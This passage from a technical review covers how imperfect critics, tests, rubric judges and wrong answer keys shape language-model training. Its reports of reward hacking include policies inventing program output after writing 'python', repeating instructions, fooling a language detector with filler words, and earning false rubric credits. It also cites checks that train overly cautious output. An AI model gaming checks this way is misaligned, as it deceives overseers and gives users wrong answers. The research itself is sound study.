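Jin and colleagues also use self-distillation, which trains the student without turning the critique into a score. The student generates an answer from the task alone. Its teacher, a copy of the same model that is given the critique, makes predictions for each token of that answer, and the student learns to match them.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, give the resulting advantage of each token:

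$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the task, $c$ is the critique, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The first term is the teacher's log probability for the token, and the second is the student's. Suppose the student gives `startswith` a probability of 0.6. If the critique explains why the check is unsafe, the teacher might give it only 0.05, and the advantage is about −2.5. If the critique discusses only the missing description, the teacher's probability should also be close to 0.6, so the advantage is near 0 and the bug remains as likely as before.

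Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, add these advantages up over the whole answer. They assume that the teacher's and student's predictions come from one consistent probability model. The sum is then

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x, y)}{P(c \mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely the critique becomes once the answer is known. An empty critique that the model would give to any answer has a sum of zero. "The function is correct" is different. If the model expects such praise more often for a function like this one than for an average attempt, the sum is positive and training strengthens the answer, including the bug.

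Even informative feedback can produce a general approval that rewards the wrong tokens. In a coding example from the same paper, the advantages were almost uniformly positive, and stock phrases gained as much as the choices that mattered. For each token, the researchers then subtracted a fraction of the log-probability that the teacher assigned when shown an unrelated task with the same answer and feedback. This removed most of the credit for stock phrases, and the signal now penalized the answer's wrong choice of algorithm.

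Kara and Ersoy found a way that a critique can directly reinforce an error. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 282 mathematics problems with step-by-step critiques from a larger model. At first, the critic only labelled correct steps as correct, but the teacher drifted towards other wordings and the advantages on those steps turned negative. They then instructed the critic to copy correct steps word for word and rewrite only the wrong one. Training with these critiques reached a best average accuracy of 35.8% on 30 held-out problems, compared with 30.6% when the teacher was given a reference solution instead and 19.7% with rewards of 0 or 1.

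Copying becomes a problem when the critic copies a mistake. In one example, the critic quoted a wrong step in full and then corrected it, and the advantages were still overwhelmingly positive. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the teacher predicts the quoted words will be repeated because they appear earlier in its context. Their critic reproduces the whole solution when it judges the solution correct, so it would also copy any error it missed, with no correction afterward. Training would then probably reinforce the error. Their critic could compare each solution with a reference solution, so it is unlikely to pass a wrong final answer, but it could still miss a faulty step that leads to the right answer.

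An error that the critique doesn't mention may also become more or less common through training if the teacher and student differ in other ways. In this experiment, the teacher was the original model with its thinking mode on, while the student had thinking off. Even where the critique adds nothing, training moves the student towards the teacher's other habits.

If a critique gives some sign of a problem, the teacher can find an error that the critique does not describe. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the feedback did not include a solution, but the teacher still correctly lowered the probability of a Python `set` and favoured a `dict`, which keeps items in order.

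*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which the policy writes a complete second answer after reading a critique, then is trained to produce such answers on the first attempt. If the critique misses an error, the second answer may repeat it, and only a separate check of that answer can keep the error out of training.

### On-policy critique distillation

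Jin and colleagues' on-policy critique distillation extends self-distillation with a filter that removes most critiques that did not help. "On-policy" means the policy trains on answers it has just written, so the critiques address its current mistakes.

Each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each question.
2. The small critic writes a critique of each answer. It may give only a general direction, such as a suggestion to check a boundary case.
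3. The policy revises each answer after reading the critique.
4. An outcome filter checks whether the revised answer is correct, and a rubric filter checks whether the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. The method keeps a critique only if it passes both filters.
5. A frozen copy of the policy reads each critique that remains and acts as teacher. The policy, without the critique, learns to match the teacher's predictions at every token of its *original* answer.

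The revised answer only tests the critique, and the policy is never trained to imitate it. The next round starts with new answers from the updated policy. Critiques that passed in earlier rounds stay in the training set.

Suppose the critic suggests testing the file function on a directory with a similar name. The policy switches to `commonpath`, the revision passes its tests, and the critique is clearly relevant. Given the hint, the teacher assigns `startswith` a lower probability, and the policy learns to do the same. If the critic misses the bug, the result is different.

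| Original answer | Revised answer after a critique that misses the error | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Still wrong | The outcome filter drops the critique, so training leaves the error alone |
| Wrong | Correct, because the policy noticed the error itself | The rubric filter may drop the critique. If it does not, the teacher gets little or no help with the error |
| Right final answer, faulty reasoning | Right final answer | The outcome filter passes the critique. If the rubric filter does too, the faulty step stays uncorrected |

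Because of the filter, most missed errors only leave examples out of the training set. This is much safer than rewarding the errors, but it leaves a gap in what the policy learns. If the critic never notices a certain kind of error, the training set will never include critiques that correct it, however many rounds the developer runs.

The outcome filter also requires a known right answer. Jin and colleagues could use it because they trained on multiple-choice science questions with known answers and on instructions like those in IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check. But they designed the method for tasks too hard for a weak supervisor to judge, and such tasks often have no answer key. A developer could use the critic itself as the outcome filter, but a critic that missed an error in the original answer would probably miss it again in the revision and approve an example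 that the filter should drop.

The method improved both policies. On IFEval, the average accuracy of Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in its best round, then fell to 39.3% by the last. That peak gain is about five questions, and the researchers identified the best round using the same 121 questions, so the true improvement is probably smaller. Both comparisons are with the policy before training, so they do not separate the benefit of the critiques from that of the filter.

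### Errors inside the critiques

Critique fine-tuning, the main subject of the paper by Wang, Yue and Chen, gives the policy a question and a flawed or correct answer, and trains it to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that answer. The idea is that the policy learns more from explaining what is wrong with an answer than from copying a good one. In testing, it answers questions directly, without writing critiques.

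A missed error here becomes part of the text that the policy imitates. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%, including missed errors, objections to correct steps and imprecise explanations. They do not say how many fell into each group, but their figures for the full dataset suggest that missed errors were not rare. More than half of the 50,000 original answers contained errors, but GPT-4o judged about 56% of them correct. If both figures are right, GPT-4o judged at least 6% of all the answers correct even though they contained errors.

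They work through one such miss. The task is to find the roots of

$$\frac{43x^2}{5} + 5x + \frac{28}{5}$$

and the answer GPT-4o read gave $(-5 \pm i\sqrt{4191})/86$. In the working, the value of $4ac$ in the quadratic formula was 238. GPT-4o repeated that value, multiplied two unrelated square roots to make the last step appear to work, and concluded that the answer "must be correct". A policy that trains on this critique learns to defend a wrong answer with invented arithmetic.

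The researchers' correction also misses an error. They point out a mistake in the last step and give the roots as $(-25 \pm 5i\sqrt{213})/86$, but they too accept 238 as the value of $4ac$, which is actually 192.64. The correct roots are $(-25 \pm i\sqrt{4191})/86$. The correction therefore changed the imaginary part of the wrong answer, which had been right.

The method worked well despite these faults. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

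| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| Imitating the original answers, over half of them wrong | 20.2% |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 38.2% |
| Imitating GPT-4o's critiques | 48.6% |

Training a model to imitate unchecked answers made it much worse, though the answers' style and format may account for some of the damage. When GPT-4o filtered the answers first, training on them improved the model slightly. Training on GPT-4o's critiques helped far more, even though about one in five had a fault. This may be because a critique contains reasoning that a verdict lacks.

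The comparison has no run with corrected critiques, so the harm from the faulty ones is still unknown. A related policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 52.0% with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini and 57.1% with critiques from GPT-4o. The weaker critic probably made more mistakes, but its correct critiques may also have been less informative.

### Can training correct errors that nobody flagged?

Training can correct errors that the critic does not flag. In the eight-answer example, flagging a bug in some answers makes it rarer in all of them. Revision can also correct a missed error, because the reviser rereads the whole answer and may notice something the critic overlooked.

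Jin and colleagues' tests without training suggest that, on instruction-following tasks, much of the improvement from critiques comes from revising at all. When Phi-4 wrote 16 answers to each IFEval task, at least one was fully correct on 77.8% of tasks. This rose to 90.8% when Phi-4 revised each answer after reading the small critic's comments on it. In another test, they looked for a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and, wherever they found one, used it for all 16 revisions. The figure was still 88.0%. On science questions, the same test gave 83.3%, slightly below the 83.8% without revision. This difference may arise because a model can compare its answer with a list of instructions more easily than it can recheck a scientific argument.

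A broader argument is that a capable model can work out the rule behind imperfect feedback. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training large models on labels from much smaller ones. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two this method recovered, taking the large model's score when trained on true labels as the upper end. If the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 90% with true labels, a score of 75% with the small model's labels recovers half the gap.

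The large models almost always did better than the small models that supervised them. With labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already learned much of what it needs in its original training, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to perform.

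When a critic misses an error, it adds one wrong label to many right ones. A reward model might still learn what an unsafe path check looks like from the bugs the critic flagged, and give a low score to an answer where the critic missed one. The policy would then learn to avoid the bug despite the wrong label.

However, the results were worst on the task closest to this use, which was predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers, as a reward model does. On that task, the large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The study also did not test reinforcement learning, during which a policy can learn to make the mistakes that its reward model still overrates. A test on fixed answers does not measure that effect.

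### Where generalisation should fail

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student model can be expected to correct its teacher's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making additional errors elsewhere. Suppose the critic catches the `startswith` bug in some functions and misses it in others for no clear reason. To reproduce the misses, a reward model would have to memorise individual functions, whereas the simpler rule is that the bug is always bad. If the critic misses the bug every time, the simplest rule that fits its verdicts is that `startswith` is fine, and the reward model can learn that rule as easily as a true one.

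Burns and colleagues warned that a strong model could learn to copy a weaker supervisor's systematic errors if those errors are easy to learn. Their preliminary experiments suggested that students do better when the supervisor's errors are harder to imitate. Longer training can also make copying worse. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels, but finding the peak requires true labels.

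Adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even against the label, reduced the copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the recovered share of the gap on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Generalisation can bring out knowledge that the model already has, but not knowledge that both the model and the critic lack. A policy that wrongly treats its `startswith` check as safe would therefore get no help from the added term, because extra confidence would only strengthen the mistake.

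Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, formalise the argument for a linear student that minimises squared error. The student inherits the part of its supervisors' errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. Fine-tuning a language model is not linear, so these figures do not carry over, but the example shows why a developer cannot tell from a critic's overall miss rate how much harm the misses will do.

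Li and Cai describe two situations that look identical without true labels, but training on the same supervisor produces a model more accurate than the supervisor in one and less accurate in the other. Telling them apart requires some trusted labels, however many unlabelled answers are available.

Real critics consistently miss some kinds of error, as CriticGPT did with types that were rare among the inserted bugs. A developer should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of error. An overall recall of 50% could mean that the critic catches half of the `startswith` bugs and half of the functions with no path check, or that it catches every function with no check and misses every `startswith` bug. Training with a reward based on the critic's verdicts should make both bugs rarer in the first case, but it can spread the `startswith` bug in the second.

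## Experiments in which wrong answers were rewarded

The most direct way to measure the harm from missed errors would be to run a critic at several balances of missed errors and hallucinated flaws, and train a separate policy at each. McAleese and colleagues described this as the ideal experiment for CriticGPT, with new human labels collected at each setting, but judged it too expensive. They did not know which balance would help labellers most. No later study appears to have run the experiment with a critic.

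Two studies from 2026 come close to separating the effects of missed errors and hallucinated flaws. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, a frozen critic supplied every reward for a policy working on machine-learning research tasks. The policy generally improved over 160 training steps, but the study did not vary the critic's balance of errors. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues compared critics as sources of reward for agents that operate Android apps. The agents trained with their own critic performed best. On a separate benchmark, that critic was also better than its rivals at both accepting successes and rejecting failures, so we can't tell from the comparison which improvement mattered.

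The best evidence therefore comes from training with imperfect tests and model judges. When a critique becomes a score, a missed error gives a wrong answer full reward, just as a gap in a test suite does. But unlike a test suite, a critic may catch a bug in one reading of a program and miss it in the next. It may also overlook the same kind of bug in every task, whereas a gap in a test suite affects only one task. Model judges are closer to critics because they also read the answer and assess it. None of these experiments covers training in which labellers read the critiques or the policy learns from revised answers.

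### A study of weak tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how gaps in a widely used test suite affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data. It used MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per problem. Programs earned a reward for passing the original tests in one arm of the experiment and the extra tests in the other.

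The two arms were otherwise the same, with 250 training problems, 400 steps and five random seeds. Zhang ran the experiment on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and repeated it on DeepSeek and Llama models of similar size. Zhang then used the extra tests to score every policy on 292 other problems.

The Qwen policies trained with the better tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead of those trained with the weak tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang had decided in advance to accept any gap below 1.5 points. During training, the policies with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward, so a developer watching only the reward would have greatly overestimated them.

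Training improved both arms by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on the others. The experiment rules out a large loss of accuracy, but it does not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be roughly a third of the average gain.

The original tests were also less faulty than they appeared. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward in the Qwen runs but failed the extra tests. Only 47.57% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input that the task ruled out, or a time limit. The share that was wrong was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for the Llama model. Because the extra tests sometimes rejected correct programs, the experiment compared two imperfect sets of tests.

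### Errors that persisted without growing

Training did not noticeably increase the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. In the Qwen runs, this share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also ran the other two models, DeepSeek and Llama, for 800 steps and again found no increase. The DeepSeek result is fairly firm, but a rise of four percentage points in the Llama runs would probably have gone undetected.

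The errors were already present in the untrained models. Zhang picked out 11 recurring mistakes and sampled new programs from the untrained models. For nine of the mistakes, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among wrongly accepted programs before training as after. The weak tests had rewarded existing mistakes, and there was no sign that the models had learned new ways to pass.

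The number of wrongly accepted programs can grow even when their share of accepted programs stays stable. If the tests accept more programs as training goes on, both correct and wrongly accepted programs can become more common, as in the earlier `startswith` example. In the longer Llama runs, wrongly accepted programs rose slightly as a fraction of all programs, according to one of Zhang's two estimates.

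Correct and wrongly accepted programs earn the same reward, so training favours the wrong ones only when no correct program in the group passes. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups in which at least one program passed. Even then, the wrong programs had little in common for the policy to learn. The 55 truly wrong programs behind the largest recurring mistake were all different.

### Random and consistent wrong acceptances

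In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to an exact checker so that they knew which wrong answers it would accept. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Some faults accepted wrong answers at random. Others accepted every wrong answer with a particular feature, such as being close to the right number or containing a certain word.

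The table gives the accuracy of two policies on 500 new problems after up to 500 training steps. Every accuracy figure comes from the exact checker.

| What the faulty checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only correct answers | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Also a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also any answer within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
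| Also any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Accepting wrong answers at random mainly slowed learning. The model of Rad and colleagues predicts this slowdown whenever Youden's index is positive, and predicts that longer training compensates for it. With a fixed number of training steps, the delay still lowered OLMo's score by up to 6 points.

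Consistently accepting wrong answers did much more damage. When the checker accepted answers within a certain range of the correct number, the policy learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every answer, so nearly all rewards in a group were equal and the advantages were zero. Accuracy stopped improving well below the level the same policy reached with an exact checker.

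The two words had different effects because the policy associated them with different ways of answering. It put "Certainly" at the start of its answer and then did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off. With "python", it wrote a Python program that it could not run, then made up the output. Training rewarded this habit until the policy had almost stopped solving the problems. The outcomes were similar across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

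Plesner and colleagues found a similar tolerance for random mistakes in code. For a random share of groups, they reversed every test result, so failures counted as passes and passes as failures. With 20% of groups reversed, the policy's average late score was within 1 point of the score with correct results, although the uncertainty allows a loss of about 3 points. If a fraction $p$ of groups is reversed at random, the average advantage is

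$$(1-2p)A$$

where $A$ is the correct advantage. At 20%, the average push is 60% as strong but still points the right way. Plesner and colleagues drew new mistakes each time a problem came up, and they note that their experiment does not represent a verifier with lasting blind spots.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

A checker's error rate measured before training describes the answers the policy writes at that point, but training changes those answers. If a feature earns a reward, the policy can add it to answers that lacked it, so a checker that accepted few wrong answers at the start may soon accept nearly all of them.

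Egashira and colleagues looked for something that would predict the outcome better. They considered how often a feature appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany correct work. The second quantity, which they call the conditional advantage, is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing feature $t$, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that answer $y_i$ would have with an exact checker. A positive value means that answers with the feature are better than average.

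They then trained many policies, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show how the two quantities interact.

| Phrase the checker always accepted | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
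| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, so the two checkers would have accepted similar shares of wrong answers at the start. Yet the policy rewarded for "to the result" reached 68% accuracy, while the one rewarded for "reason step by" fell to 2%. The policy writes "to the result" while adding numbers, so using the phrase more often did not stop it from doing the sum. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions over and over without answering.

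The phrase "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer and did almost no harm. Correct answers earned rewards too, and most of them lacked the phrase, so it became less common as the policy improved. Harmful features therefore did the most damage when the policy already used them fairly often.

Another test shows more directly that a lower initial error rate does not always lead to a better policy. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted answers close to the correct number and removed the half of the accepted range on one side of that number. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it produced worse policies, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range taught the policy to aim consistently too high or too low.

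### Model judges as the reward

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges that read a program and predicted which tests it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with real tests and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. This suggests that the policy was getting better at satisfying the judge and worse at writing correct programs. But there was only one run per judge, and the judges differed in more than their rate of missed errors.

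A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts how well it will work in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. But Huang and colleagues found that model judges could be more accurate than rule-based checkers on fixed answers and still produce worse policies, because the policies learned to exploit the judges. Gupta and Joshi also report that deliberate attacks can make model judges approve worthless answers, and that policies sometimes find similar weaknesses during ordinary training.

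*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from training a small model on school mathematics problems. When a verifier measures the wrong thing, the model gets better at whatever the verifier measures, rather than just learning more slowly.

### Wrong credit for rubric items

A rubric lists separate criteria for judging an answer, such as whether a medical answer names a particular side effect. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge misses an error when it gives credit for something the answer does not contain.

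Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Every 25 steps, they examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if three more capable models checked the same answer and all rejected it.

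Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. These figures cover only new credits, not all credits. Some of the rise could come from a shortage of real improvements later in training.

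A separate test on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, confirms that the weak judge led to a worse policy. The policy trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that missed one of several requirements in a criterion. Another fifth went to answers that were on the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the two made a similar mix of mistakes, which barely changed during training. A policy can probably collect such credits on almost any question by mentioning many relevant topics without being precise.

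Even with the stronger judge, training made the answers more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. When strong models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred those of the untrained policy. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including things and did not specify other failures. A critic that checks only a fixed list of problems could have the same weakness, even if it checks every item correctly.

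### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

A checker that compares answers with the answer key perfectly can still reward wrong answers if the key is incorrect. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, built such a key for 12,769 mathematics problems using wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained the same model to match it.

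The trained model scored 9.0 percentage points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained with a correct answer key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required format. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with the correct key, because it already tended to give the wrong answers that now earned a reward. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The model became more certain of its mistakes and had less reason to try other solutions. When given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

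Smaller shares of wrong labels reduced accuracy less. With 10% wrong labels, average accuracy over the benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with correct labels. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier study were correct. That study had reported that training on entirely wrong labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones.

The researchers also tested mistakes that people had made in a real dataset of questions and database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected the 62% that were faulty. Each of five models was 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

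In these experiments, an incorrect reference answer usually causes the correct answer to be rejected too, so they do not isolate the effect of missed errors. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the reference answers, accuracy fell below the untrained model's, although the model could rarely match the numbers. A critic that misses an error in one answer can still accept a correct answer to the same question, so its missed errors should do less harm than an equal number of incorrect reference answers.

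### When a missed error spreads

Weak tests barely changed the accuracy of Zhang's policies, while a checker that accepted one particular word ruined Egashira and colleagues' policies. Gupta and Joshi attribute such differences more to whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it than to the error rate. A missed error spreads if the policy can make it more often and training keeps rewarding it.

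Random mistakes do not meet this condition, because no change in the policy's answers makes them more likely. Zhang's weak tests met it only in part. They accepted the same wrong program every time, but the mistakes differed from problem to problem, so learning what passed one problem's tests would not help the policy pass another's. The word "python", by contrast, worked on every arithmetic problem. Similarly, an imprecise answer could earn credit from the weak rubric judge on many questions.

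The effect of a faulty checker also depends on what the policy tends to write. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training, and the faulty checker did no harm. But when the checker accepted answers close to the correct number, this policy's accuracy fell during training, while the other policies' accuracy had only levelled off. A developer therefore can't assume that a critic that worked with one policy will be safe with another.

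How consistently the checker makes an error also matters. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word, and training was close to normal. This fits the earlier calculation, in which training made a bug rarer even though the critic missed it half the time.

Even if a critic always accepts the buggy `startswith` check, the bug is unlikely to spread beyond functions that restrict access to a directory. But if the critic also tends to accept any program with a confident explanation, the policy can exploit that weakness on any programming task. To judge the danger, a developer needs to know what the wrongly accepted answers have in common and how easily the policy could produce more like them.

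## What hallucinated flaws do to the trained model

A hallucinated flaw does harm when training treats a sound answer as a bad one. For example, a correct version of the file function resolves the path with `abspath` and then uses `commonpath` to check that the result is inside `/safedir`. The critic might still repeat the false claim from critique C that `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes the check. That claim can affect the policy through a labeller's rating, a revision or a reward.

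### Ratings from a misled labeller

Suppose a labeller compares this correct version with the buggy one, and the critic misses the real bug. Without the invented complaint, both functions look fine and the labeller chooses based on something else, such as length. The complaint gives the labeller a reason to choose the buggy function, so the reward model is trained to score the buggy function above the correct one.

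The labeller can protect against this by testing the complaint. Calling the function with the path named in the complaint raises a `PermissionError`, which disproves it in seconds. A vaguer complaint, such as "the path handling is unsafe", takes longer to disprove and probably misleads more people. Labellers also don't always check, as the mistakes of some CriticGPT users showed.

### Revisions that break correct work

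A model that revises the function in response to the complaint might add this line:

```python
if ".." in path: raise PermissionError(path)
```

The function now wrongly rejects `/safedir/reports/../index.txt`, which lies inside the directory, and a file named `draft..txt`. Supervised training on the revision teaches the policy this mistake.

Jin and colleagues' tests of revision without training show how much a bad critique can harm revised answers. Phi-4 revised its answers to the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond using either each answer's own critique or a single critique reused for all answers to the same question. The reused critique was a random one, a "best" one that had turned a wrong answer into a correct one, or a "worst" one that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where such a critique existed. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct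 final answer.

| Critique used in the revision | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no revision) | 50.51 | 74.75 | 83.84 |
| Each answer's own critique | 51.99 | 77.27 | 90.40 |
| Best critique, reused | 51.52 | 80.30 | 92.42 |
| Random critique, reused | 51.99 | 72.22 | 87.37 |
| Worst critique, reused | 51.52 | 68.18 | 83.33 |

With 16 attempts, the worst critiques eliminated the entire benefit of revising. Part of that loss comes from reusing a single critique, since even a random one led to worse results than each answer's own critique. The worst critique led to a score about four percentage points, or eight questions, lower than the random one did.

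These scores probably understate the damage to sound answers. A question counts as solved if any attempt is correct, so a critique could spoil 15 of 16 correct answers without changing the score. If the revisions became training targets, all 15 would teach the policy something false. A developer who trains on revisions should therefore measure how often revising makes a correct answer wrong. Jin and colleagues' distillation method discards critiques that lead to a wrong revision. The worst critiques may not contain hallucinated flaws, because vague advice or chance can also spoil a revision.

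### One false alarm among eight correct answers

Suppose the critique is used as a reward, and the policy writes eight correct versions of the function. A perfect critic gives all eight a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. If the critic wrongly flags one version, the mean reward falls to 0.875 and the standard deviation rises to 0.33, so the flagged version gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others each get +0.38.

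The false alarm produces a training signal where there was nothing to learn, and the push against the flagged version is seven times as strong as the push towards any other. If the critic had flagged four of the eight, the advantages would have been only −1 and +1. A critic that rarely raises false alarms therefore produces few wrong pushes on easy tasks, but each one is large.

On hard tasks, a false alarm mostly destroys information. Suppose only one of the eight versions is correct. With a perfect critic, the correct version gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong version gets −0.38. If the critic also flags the correct version, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group.

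### Random and consistent false alarms

If the false alarm is equally likely to fall on any of the eight correct versions, each has a one-in-eight chance of −2.65 and a seven-in-eight chance of +0.38, which average to zero. Over many groups the wrong pushes cancel, provided the false alarms don't fall more often on some kinds of correct answer than on others.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives the general rule for random mistakes. In this report's terms, the average reward is

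$$m + J r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $m$ is the share of wrong answers that the critic passes, and $J$ is Youden's index. Subtracting the group's average removes $m$, so random false alarms, like random misses, weaken the lesson without reversing it. A critic that catches every error but flags 20% of correct answers has a $J$ of 0.8, and correct answers still earn 0.8 more on average.

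The averaging takes time, and a training run may end before it is complete. Egashira and colleagues found that random rejections mainly delayed learning, although Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo finished lower when the checker rejected half of the model's correct answers. In Plesner and colleagues' coding experiments, reversing the results of 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. The drop may be larger for individual answers because those mistakes scramble the ranking within a group. However, only two runs had individual mistakes, and these included wrong acceptances as well as wrong rejections.

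Consistent false alarms do not cancel out over training. Suppose four of the eight correct functions check for `..` after `abspath` has already removed it. The check does nothing, but the critic wrongly flags the four functions that lack it. Those four get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. The same happens in every similar group, so the policy learns to add the useless check.

Once every function includes what the critic flagged as missing, the critic has nothing to flag and the advantages return to zero. The false alarm rate has fallen, although the critic is no better. Consistent false alarms can therefore limit themselves, because training moves the policy away from answers that the critic wrongly rejects. Consistent missed errors cannot, since training moves the policy towards answers that the critic wrongly accepts. The lasting harm from false alarms depends on what the policy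 gives up to avoid them.

### What policies give up to avoid rejection

Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task. One checker rejected correct answers that contained `\[`, a marker the policies often used to open a displayed formula. The policies first stopped using the marker, which delayed their improvement at arithmetic, but they then reached about the same accuracy as with an exact checker.

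A more extreme checker rejected every answer in English, so at the start almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, but after a longer delay.

Accuracy does not measure what these policies lost. The exact checker graded only the final number, so a correct answer in Chinese scored as well as one in English, although an English-speaking user might not understand it. A critic that wrongly flags short answers, or the use of a particular programming library, could also change what the policy writes without lowering its measured accuracy.

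If a critic rejects every answer in some domain, all the rewards there are 0, and training on that domain cannot improve the policy. Gupta and Joshi list this plateau among the effects of wrong rejections, but Egashira and colleagues only argued that it would happen and did not test it.

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues on OpenAI's code-review team wrote that the automated checks used in training can be over-sensitive, because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. But they warned that training a model too hard to satisfy these checks may teach it "overly cautious or stylised outputs" that frustrate users. They did not report how often this happens.

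In the file function, caution might mean adding the useless check for dots and then special handling for inputs the task never mentioned. Each addition could prevent a complaint without fixing a bug. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because the code still works. A developer would have to look at the code itself, for example by comparing its length and the number of defensive checks before and after training.

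### Training with checkers that reject correct answers

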